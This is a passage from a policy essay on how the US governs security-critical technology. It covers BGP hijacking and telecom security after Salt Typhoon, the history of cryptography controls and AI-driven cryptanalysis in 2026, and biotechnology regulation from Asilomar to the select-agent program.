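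If two announcements cover the same address, a router uses the one for the smaller block. In February 2008 the Pakistani government ordered the country's networks to block YouTube, which was then announcing a block of 1,024 addresses. Pakistan Telecom announced a block of 256 of those addresses to divert YouTube's traffic within Pakistan. Its provider in Hong Kong passed the route on to the rest of the world. Routers everywhere used the smaller block, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. YouTube then announced the same 256 addresses, followed by two blocks of 128, and the provider eventually withdrew the false route.

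That hijacking was an accident, but a spy could hijack traffic on purpose, copy it and forward it to the right place, and users might not notice. *The Politics of Internet Security* (Sherman, 2020) quotes NIST as calling BGP hijacking "one of the greatest current threats to today's Internet".

As a partial remedy, the holder of an address block can publish a digitally signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject conflicting announcements. This would have exposed Pakistan Telecom's route as false in 2008, but it does not stop a hijacker who falsely claims to be on the path to the correct network. Signing also protects the holder only if other networks check the record, so each network's safety depends on what others are willing to spend on checking.

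Several bodies have some influence over the problem:

- Network operators can reject a false route or disconnect the neighbor that sent it. Only they can stop a hijacking while it is happening.
- The American Registry for Internet Numbers, a nonprofit, lets address holders in the United States sign their records, but it cannot make anyone check them. Nor can ICANN.
- NIST writes technical guidance, and CISA can tell civilian federal agencies how to protect their own networks.
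- The Justice Department can prosecute hijackers, if it can identify and arrest them.
- The FCC has the best claim to authority over commercial carriers, but its legal powers over internet service are weak.

In June 2024 the FCC proposed requiring broadband companies to write plans for securing their routes and the nine largest to report on their progress. It had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when a federal appeals court held that broadband falls outside the law under which the FCC regulates telephone companies. Following *Loper Bright*, the judges did not defer to the FCC's reading of the law.

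The FCC can refuse or revoke a license to provide telecommunications service, and between 2019 and 2022 it did so to three Chinese state-owned carriers. But this power gives it little control over a company's other connections, because a company can rent space in an American data center and exchange internet traffic there without such a license. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Stranger Pings* (2026) found that the three carriers still had "extensive unregulated footprints" in the United States. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to servers used by the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon. This does not prove that the carrier helped the hackers, because internet traffic often crosses networks whose owners know nothing about it.

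### Salt Typhoon and the FCC's brief mandate

In September 2024 Americans learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese government, had broken into the country's telephone and internet companies. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* counts at least nine victims, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers obtained records of whom people called, when, for how long and from where, and in some cases intercepted calls and texts. They reportedly focused on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump and JD Vance. Congress had created insurance and indemnity for nuclear accidents but not for losses like these, so the people whose calls the hackers intercepted largely bore the harm themselves.

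In January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the FCC tried to create a binding duty for carriers to secure their networks. It relied on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires carriers to make court-ordered wiretaps possible. Section 105 of the act requires carriers to ensure that interceptions on their premises happen only with lawful authorization. The FCC reasoned that a carrier therefore had to keep out hackers as well as unauthorized police, and would probably break the law if it neglected basic precautions such as changing default passwords and fixing known flaws. The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed that a much wider range of companies, including broadcasters and satellite operators, adopt security plans.

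Industry groups asked the FCC to reconsider. On 20 November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the commission voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposal. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) gives two main reasons. The first is that the earlier commission had turned a law about wiretaps in one part of a network into a rule for managing all of it. The second is that cooperation was working better, because carriers had agreed to repair flaws faster, tighten access and share more information.

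The legal objection is serious. Congress wrote CALEA to help the police listen to calls, and the January ruling stretched it to cover a danger Congress had not addressed, much as the Commerce Department later stretched export law to cover Anthropic's models. After *Loper Bright*, a court might well have struck the ruling down. The practical argument is weaker. According to the FCC's own order, Salt Typhoon got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which the carriers had failed to fix when security was voluntary. The carriers also promised improvements only "where practical and commensurate with the risk". In a letter posted by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell complained that the carriers had given her none of the evidence she requested to show that the intruders were gone.

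Anna Gomez, the commissioner who voted against the reversal, argued that CALEA did give the FCC enough authority and that voluntary cooperation could not stop hackers backed by a foreign state, according to GRC Report's *FCC Backs Away from Earlier Cybersecurity Mandate*. USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) gave the industry's view that detailed rules had made it harder for companies to protect their networks. That argument is less convincing because the ruling's examples were precautions that any competent carrier should already take, rather than elaborate paperwork.

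The FCC does impose security duties where it has a clear means of control. In 2025 it required licensees of undersea internet cables to write and carry out cybersecurity plans. A cable needs a federal license to land in the United States, no matter who built it, so the FCC could attach conditions without reinterpreting a wiretap law.

In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department host a working group on telecommunications security. The group would write voluntary practices, and companies could choose to have an outside assessor certify that they followed them. Warner had criticized the FCC's reversal, arguing that voluntary codes without penalties would not stop Chinese hackers. His support for a voluntary bill suggests that a mandatory one has little chance in this Congress.

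### CISA and incident reporting in late 2026

CISA knew about some of the weaknesses in telephone networks well before Salt Typhoon became public. A June 2022 report it had commissioned found "major structural vulnerabilities" that let attackers anywhere in the world compromise American networks. Gallagher (2026) reveals in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that CISA withheld the report for four years despite pressure from Congress. Senator Ron Wyden says that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. His claim goes further than the evidence, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through one of the main weaknesses the report identified, an old system for exchanging calls and texts between telephone companies. One of them did say the hackers had used it for early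 reconnaissance. Still, CISA can only persuade companies to act, and it loses much of its influence over them when it keeps its warnings secret.

CISA has also lost nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its staff, since President Trump returned to office. In August, House Democrats asked GAO to examine the effects (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). CISA is now rebuilding and plans to hire about 250 people, roughly a quarter of the number who left (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). In October it began a yearlong review of its services.

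CISA's most important new power has not yet taken effect. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, directed CISA to write a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline, after many companies had asked for a narrower and less burdensome version. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review on 10 November, when only civilian federal agencies had to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The rule would help CISA warn other companies sooner, but it would not require a telephone company to fix the flaws that let hackers in.

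## Strong cryptography: a state secret that academics and companies made public

No agency has a general duty to secure the internet, so internet users protect themselves largely with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s both sides needed the same key, and someone had to deliver it safely beforehand. Public-key cryptography removed that step by giving each person a matching pair of keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, so a customer can send a card number to a shop she has never dealt with.

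The trick depends on arithmetic that is easy to do but hard to reverse. Suppose a shop secretly picks the prime numbers 3 and 11, multiplies them, and publishes 33 along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, a customer works out 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The shop, whose private key is 7, multiplies seven 31s together, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key, but real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and no one has published a way to split those with an ordinary computer.

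### A secret discovery and a public one

For most of the 20th century, governments did nearly all the serious work on codes. In the United States, the NSA designed the government's ciphers and broke those of other countries. It was responsible for protecting only official secrets. Private firms also sold cipher machines. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the most important of these firms, the Swiss company Crypto AG, which went on selling weakened machines to foreign governments for decades.

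Government researchers were the first to invent public-key cryptography. James Ellis, who worked for the British eavesdropping agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that it was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon added a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ made little use of these ideas and kept them secret until December 1997.

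By then the secret was worthless, because Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University had published the idea in 1976, with their own method for agreeing on a key. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT rediscovered essentially what Cocks had found. Their system, known as RSA after their initials, appeared in a journal in 1978. The National Science Foundation had helped pay for both teams' work, and the Navy's research office had also helped pay for RSA. This funding gave the government no control over the results, which supports leaving funding out of the hypothesis.

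### The Data Encryption Standard

The government's first attempt to manage civilian encryption succeeded on its own terms. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, later renamed NIST, asked for a cipher that could protect unclassified federal data. IBM offered one, and the bureau asked the NSA to check it. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the NSA tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. The cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

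Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Diffie and Hellman objected that 56 bits was too few, and described a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. The time such a machine would need to try every key shows what the argument was about:

| Key length | Where it was used or proposed | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Software that companies could easily export in the 1990s | 1 second |
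| 48 bits | The NSA's preference for DES | 5 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | IBM's earlier version | 7 months |
| 128 bits | PGP, from 1992 | 11 billion billion years |

The NSA had helped produce DES, a well-designed cipher with a key short enough for a rich attacker to guess. In 1977 only a government could have afforded the machine to do it. Critics also suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the cipher's internal tables, but they were wrong. Around 1990 academics discovered a powerful new attack and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers had known of the attack since 1974 and had kept quiet at the NSA's request.

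DES spread because federal agencies had to use it when they encrypted unclassified data, and banks wanted a cipher with official approval. It remained the standard for two decades. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. DES also gave university researchers a serious cipher to study, and the NSA could not direct the field that grew up around it.

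### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

Congress had made nuclear weapons data secret as soon as anyone produced it. The NSA had no such law for cryptography, so it tried other laws. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to disclose what is in their patent applications. In 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office issued secrecy orders to George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and to a group in Seattle that had invented a cheap voice scrambler. The inventors went to the press, and the government lifted both orders within months. Secrecy orders work well on military contractors, who have little to gain from a public fight. They also could not stop a researcher who published without applying for a patent.

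An NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography papers might break arms export law. At a conference in October 1977, Hellman presented two graduate students' work himself because Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily. In 1978, the Justice Department advised the White House that requiring licenses for private scientists' ideas was probably unconstitutional.

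Persuasion was the NSA's remaining option, so its director, Bobby Inman, asked for talks. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended that researchers send the NSA their papers before publication, though they could ignore its comments. Many took part for a few years, but the practice then faded. It depended on the goodwill of people who advanced their careers by publishing, and foreign researchers had no reason to join.

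### Software as a weapon

Export controls lasted longer because they gave the government power over companies, which had business to lose. The State Department's list of munitions included encryption software, so selling a product with strong encryption abroad required the same kind of license as selling a missile. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export products with 40-bit keys, which were much weaker. Many didn't want to maintain two versions, so they also sold the weak one in the United States, even though no law restricted encryption there.

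Export controls on cryptography were poorly suited to the internet. In August 1995, a French student broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using computers he had access to. Foreign firms were free to sell stronger encryption. The controls still posed a risk in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

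Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, showed how little export controls could do about free software. In 1991 he wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), which let ordinary people encrypt email, and gave it away. A friend posted it online, and it soon spread abroad. The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993, though a conviction could not have recalled the copies already in circulation. During the investigation, MIT Press published the code as a book, which anyone could legally export and then type or scan back into a computer. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. To convict Zimmermann, they would have had to prove that he exported the program himself, and a trial might have led a court to strike down the rules.

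### The Clipper chip

By 1993 the government accepted that the public would have strong encryption and tried to keep a copy of the keys. The NSA designed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Each chip also had its own built-in key, and the government would split a copy of it between NIST and the Treasury. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data that identified it. Police with legal authority to listen could use this block to find both halves of the built-in key and decrypt the call.

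Use of the Clipper chip was voluntary, and the government hoped its own purchases would make the chip the standard. The Justice Department bought about 9,000 Clipper telephones from AT&T, far too few to set a standard. Foreign customers did not want telephones whose keys were held by the U.S. government, and 80% of Americans opposed the plan in a 1994 poll. In 1962 the government had bought enough microchips to shape their development, but it was only a minor customer for telephones.

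In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Labs, found a flaw in Clipper's design. The receiving chip verified the identifying block with a checksum, a short number calculated from the data. This checksum was so short that a user could try made-up blocks until one passed, and the two chips would then encrypt the call normally while leaving the police with a useless block. The NSA could have fixed this with a longer checksum. The embarrassment did more damage, because the chip's design was secret and an outsider had needed only a little time with a test version to defeat its main purpose, and by 1996 the Clipper project was over.

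### How the controls ended

In May 1996, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a study that Congress had requested. Most of the members had security clearances and had seen the classified arguments. The committee concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the harms, that no law should restrict it at home, and that export controls should loosen in stages. It also found that the public could debate the policy properly without the classified evidence. After that, officials found it harder to answer critics by hinting at such evidence.

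Court cases added pressure on the export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program and learned that he needed an arms license. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that computer source code is speech under the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never decided it. In April 2000, a different appeals court ruled more narrowly for Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were lawful. No final judgment struck down the export controls, though people often remember these cases as having ended them. The cases did make the controls legally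 risky to keep.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which controls dual-use goods. Under the new rules, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys, and the Justice Department gained a say in licenses. Few customers wanted products with key recovery. More than 250 members of the House co-sponsored a bill to free encryption exports, and in January 2000 the administration relented, letting companies sell products with keys of any length to most private customers abroad after a single technical review.

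Commercial pressure probably contributed more to this outcome than the courts did. Online shopping needed strong encryption, American software firms were losing sales, and the NSA and FBI had no comparable industry on their side. The state also could not restrict encryption the way it could guard uranium and launch ranges, because anyone with a computer and a mathematics paper could make a cipher.

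### The risk of weak encryption

NIST decides which ciphers the civilian government should trust. It replaced DES in 2001 after an open competition that two Belgians won. Federal agencies must follow its standards, and most companies do so because their customers expect it. But as with computer security generally, NIST cannot make a company abandon a weak cipher, and it does not compensate anyone when a cipher fails.

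Since the Computer Security Act, NIST has had to consult the NSA, whose spying benefits from weak encryption. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC, a method written by NSA staff for generating the random numbers from which computers make keys. The method used two published constants, and in 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen the constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the output. NIST left the standard in place. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to put weaknesses into encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. NIST then told people to stop using Dual_EC, and outside reviewers urged it to hire more cryptographers of its own.

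The NSA has never confirmed that it kept the secret number, but the episode did harm either way. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes equipment for companies and governments, discovered that intruders had replaced one of the constants in its products, in effect changing the lock on a back door to fit their own key.

### The risk that criminals use strong encryption

No agency is responsible for the opposite danger, that encryption is too good for the police to break. Congress came closest to assigning that responsibility in the 1994 wiretap law that the FCC later tried to use against Salt Typhoon, but that law doesn't require telephone companies to decrypt a call if the customer holds the key. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, then withdrew the request after paying someone else to unlock it.

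Investigators do lose evidence to encryption, though the FBI has been unreliable about how much. It told Congress that encryption had kept it out of almost 7,800 devices in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. Security officials answer that spies can also use any special access built for the police. The Salt Typhoon hacks support this argument, because the hackers reportedly reached the systems that telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. In December 2024 CISA advised prominent people to use only end-to-end encrypted messages, which even the company carrying them cannot read. The FBI had complained about that kind of service for a decade. Both agencies were doing their jobs, and Congress has never decided which one's position should prevail.

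### AI and the new standards

A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, would break both RSA and its main successor, elliptic-curve cryptography. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, recalls in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA urged people in 2005 to adopt elliptic curves, then in 2015 told those who had not yet done so to hold off because of quantum computers. NIST ran another open competition and published the first post-quantum standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is very hard in so many dimensions without a shortcut, which serves as the private key.

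Private companies are now testing these systems with AI. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering. According to CyberScoop, the attack halved HAWK's effective key strength. HAWK was still only a candidate, and Anthropic used its model to contribute to the review process, which is meant to find such weaknesses before a scheme becomes a standard.

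On 16 November Anthropic sent several outside cryptographers a set of findings on lattices, which it published on 30 November. The most important is a quantum algorithm that attacks "structured" lattices. Two NIST standards already in use, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the repeating pattern in these lattices for their efficiency. The outside experts' assessment, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), concludes that the attack takes vastly more computation against both standards than the best attacks already known. It would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations.

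The result matters because enlarging the structured pieces of the lattice adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. Let *n* be the size of each piece. If an attack takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>512</sup>. The number of steps in the new attack grows more like *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>, and in the simplest version of that formula the same doubling raises it only from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>81</sup>. (The actual step counts are enormously higher, so only the growth is informative.) NIST's standards keep *n* at 256 and add more pieces, so the discovery does not directly provide a way to break them. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether improvements will make the standards easier to break. It advises organizations to keep moving to the standards, at the highest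 security level they can support, and wants NIST to approve alternatives based on different mathematics.

On 3 December, NIST responded to Anthropic's tests of the mathematics. NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organizations to switch to them faster.

### A second discovery, still secret

By then a different finding had caused more alarm. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement posted on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said each had found weaknesses in the encryption's underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect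 the post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods.

No one has officially named the affected ciphers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects the clues, which point toward a widely used 256-bit elliptic curve that NIST approved. He complains that NIST named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private disclosures, while the NSA gave more useful technical advice. This is surprising because NIST is responsible for the civilian standards and many cryptographers have distrusted the NSA since Dual_EC. NIST does plan to publish a new schedule that retires the old ciphers sooner.

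British officials were in a similar position. Their National Cyber Security Centre had already advised organizations to keep to its existing timetable after the lattice papers (Woollacott, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, 2026). On 3 December its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the other discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, and that Whitehouse referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA. Whitehouse insisted that Britain's 2030 deadline for the most important systems was not optional.

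An executive order in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. American companies have no general deadline, so they will decide how quickly to move and will pay for it themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to convert their systems in the first half of 2027.

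The NSA is again trying to see cryptographic research before the public does. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, describes proposals to require security clearances for sensitive work at AI companies and to let the agency see significant code-breaking results first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the NSA's request.

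The agency has a better chance than it had in 1981, when it needed the cooperation of scattered academics. A few companies now own the models that make the discoveries, and those companies want the government's goodwill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly accepted that the government should decide who sees what. Delaying publication can also be justified, because an attack published before people can replace the cipher helps thieves and spies first.

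But the old objection to secrecy still holds. One source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If so, secrecy gives defenders a head start of a few weeks, which helps only if they use it. Many can't, because they don't know which cipher to replace first. CIRG wants the companies to share more, including which systems their models failed to break. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposals would become binding rules, or which agency would enforce them.

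## Biotechnology: self-imposed rules, then three regulators

Federal grants helped pay for both public-key cryptography and genetic engineering, but only the biologists had to follow safety rules in return. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued those rules in 1976, after scientists had asked for limits. A university that ignored the rules could lose its grants, but a company that took no grants faced no such penalty. The main federal policies on risky biological research still have this gap fifty years later.

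### From university laboratories to Genentech

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Lukiw (2023), in *A tribute to Dr. Paul Berg (1926–2023)*, credits Berg's laboratory at Stanford with the first such molecule, reported in 1972, which combined DNA from the gut bacterium *E. coli* with DNA from the virus SV40. The next year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed that bacteria would copy a foreign gene as they multiplied. Genes carry the instructions for proteins, so a vat of bacteria with the right human gene could produce a human hormone.

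Federal grants supported this work, but the government let the two universities patent Cohen and Boyer's method and license it to companies. Boyer and an investor, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech in 1976. Two years later, its scientists and their partners got bacteria to make human insulin, which Eli Lilly began selling after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1982. The government was an important funder, but it never owned the technology or bought much of it.

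### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

Berg had planned to put his hybrid DNA into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Other scientists objected, since SV40 causes tumors in hamsters, and he held back. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the first was giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the second was linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. *Trust in Science* adds that the first category also covered genes for bacterial toxins. The letter advised caution, not a pause, about splicing in other animal DNA.

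Researchers observed the pause, and in February 1975 more than 140 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide what should replace it. They were excited about new drugs but also "terrified" of accidentally creating diseases that could spread beyond the laboratory, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*. Lawyers at the meeting warned that anyone who fell ill could sue. Most participants agreed to resume work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. They could contain an organism physically, with filters and sealed cabinets, or biologically, by using a strain too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the agreement covered accidents but not deliberate misuse.

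The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that turning these principles into detailed rules fell to NIH because it was the main funder of the research and had the necessary scientific authority. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, recalled in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that he had found Asilomar "both exciting and confusing". NIH's guidelines, issued in June 1976, set four levels of physical containment and banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of an engineered organism into the environment. Each university needed a committee to check its researchers' plans.

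The guidelines were not a regulation, so NIH enforced them through its grants. In 1981 it took grants away from Martin Cline, a Los Angeles researcher who had tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without approval. Old grants give the government little influence, which is why it could not control what became of the RSA cipher. But a biologist who needs a new grant every few years has a strong reason to follow the funder's rules. The hypothesis was therefore too simple in leaving out funding, because a funder can have the same kind of leverage as a major customer for as long as the recipient depends on the money.

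The NIH guidelines required very strict containment for human genes, so in 1978 a Harvard team racing to produce insulin took its experiment to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. Its competitor Genentech took no NIH money and built its insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human tissue, so it could work in an ordinary laboratory. Most companies said they would follow the guidelines anyway, because an accident could have brought lawsuits and a restrictive new law. From 1980, NIH let them register their work voluntarily.

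### The bills of 1977 and the Cambridge ordinance

In March 1977, a federal interagency committee led by Fredrickson concluded that no existing law or combination of laws covered all recombinant DNA work, and it asked for a new one. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an independent commission to regulate the research, while a House bill would have given the job to the health department. Both proposals would have covered private laboratories.

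Members introduced more than a dozen bills in that Congress, but none became law. Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against Kennedy's commission, and new evidence helped them. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to start an epidemic, even with foreign genes in it. Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill that September. Scientists who had asked for rules in 1974 now argued that they had overestimated the danger. They were probably right about most experiments, and NIH soon relaxed the guidelines. But the bills would also have settled who had authority over a dangerous private experiment, a question that remained even if most experiments were safe.

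In 1976 Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected. The city council asked for a pause on the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of residents, most of whom had no scientific training. The board spent months questioning experts and recommended letting the research go ahead with extra safeguards. A February 1977 city ordinance required everyone in Cambridge who used recombinant DNA to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever paid for the work. Cambridge later became the center of American biotechnology, which suggests that companies value clear local rules, or at least tolerate them.

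### Three agencies for one field

The guidelines worked less well once companies wanted to use engineered organisms outdoors. Researchers at the University of California had deleted a gene from a common bacterium, which helps frost form on leaves, hoping the altered version would protect crops. NIH approved a field test in 1983. Opponents sued, and a federal judge stopped it in 1984 because NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. A company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, was developing the same bacterium with its own money. NIH had no legal power over the company, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided the bacterium was a pesticide because it displaced a pest. When the EPA learned that the company had already injected the bacterium into trees on its roof, it suspended the company's permit and fined it. The company finally ran its field test in a strawberry field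 in April 1987.

In June 1986, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Its principle was that agencies should judge a product by what it is and does, regardless of how it was made. The FDA would therefore review a genetically engineered drug like any other drug, the EPA would handle engineered pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture would handle risks to crops and livestock. The framework required no new law, and each agency already had inspectors and experts. It also meant that the first biotechnology products faced regulators with binding powers before they reached the market, although private firms had developed them.

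StarLink, a corn plant with a bacterial gene for a protein that kills insects, passed through all three agencies in the late 1990s:

| Agency | What it examined | Decision on StarLink |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture Department | Whether the plant could act as a pest and harm other plants | Growers needed no further permits |
| EPA | Whether the insecticide inside the plant was safe | Approved for animal feed but not for human food, because the protein might cause allergies |
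| FDA | Whether food or feed from the plant was safe | Reviewed the corn as feed, in a consultation that companies enter voluntarily |

Each decision made sense separately. But farmers, grain elevators and mills mix corn from many fields, and no agency made sure that feed corn stayed out of food. The EPA left that to the company, Aventis, which was supposed to get growers to keep StarLink separate from other corn. In September 2000 campaigners announced that they had found StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled about 300 products. Government scientists tested people who reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that the protein had caused the reactions. Aventis and its partners later agreed to pay farmers $110 million for lost sales, and the EPA stopped approving crops for feed alone.

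A product can also avoid review by all three agencies. Scotts, a lawn-care company, developed a Kentucky bluegrass that survives a common weedkiller. The Agriculture Department regulated engineered plants under a law against plant pests, which usually applied because developers used DNA from a plant virus or bacterium. Scotts used no such DNA, so in 2011 the department decided that it had no authority over the grass. The EPA did not have to approve the grass because it made no pesticide, and the FDA had little to examine because people don't eat it. Four years earlier, Scotts had paid a $500,000 penalty because pollen and seed from another engineered grass had escaped from test plots in Oregon. The department had authority over that grass because of how Scotts had made it, although the 1986 framework was supposed to avoid distinguishing between products by how they were made.

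In 2020 the department adopted rules based more on a plant's new traits. A federal judge struck them down in December 2024, which brought back the older test.

### Anthrax and the list of dangerous pathogens

The government controls the most dangerous natural pathogens much more tightly. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a private collection. Possessing them was legal, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud for lying on the order. Congress responded in 1996 with a law regulating transfers of the worst pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Laboratories that already had them did not need to register.

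In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Congress then made it a crime to possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, without registering, and in 2002 it required background checks for everyone with access to them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run the select agent program, which covers about 60 pathogens and toxins. The two agencies can inspect a laboratory, forbid certain experiments and revoke its registration. The rules apply equally to companies, universities and federal laboratories.

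The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher there, had acted alone. Ivins had died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Academies panel found in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but could not prove it alone. The family of the first person killed sued the government for failing to secure the anthrax, and the government paid them $2.5 million.

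If the FBI was right, the worst biological attack in American history came from a laboratory that the state owned, staffed and guarded. Owning the laboratory gave the Army complete control over the building but did not ensure that it supervised the people inside. One man's crime is limited evidence, and more of the failures will happen in government laboratories because they hold a large share of the most dangerous material. But the Army had another serious failure that involved no crime. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over more than a decade. Dugway's staff believed they had killed the anthrax with radiation.

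The more important safeguard, as at the Hanford plutonium works, is an inspector who doesn't work for the laboratory. The CDC enforces the select-agent rules but also runs laboratories that must follow them, so the Agriculture Department inspects those laboratories.

This program is strong because a laboratory needs a physical sample of a pathogen, and access to samples can be controlled. That control has weakened as scientists have learned to make viruses from DNA they can order. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought by mail for about $100,000. Horsepox is not on the American list. A private drug company paid for the work because it wanted a vaccine.

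### The 2025 order on risky research

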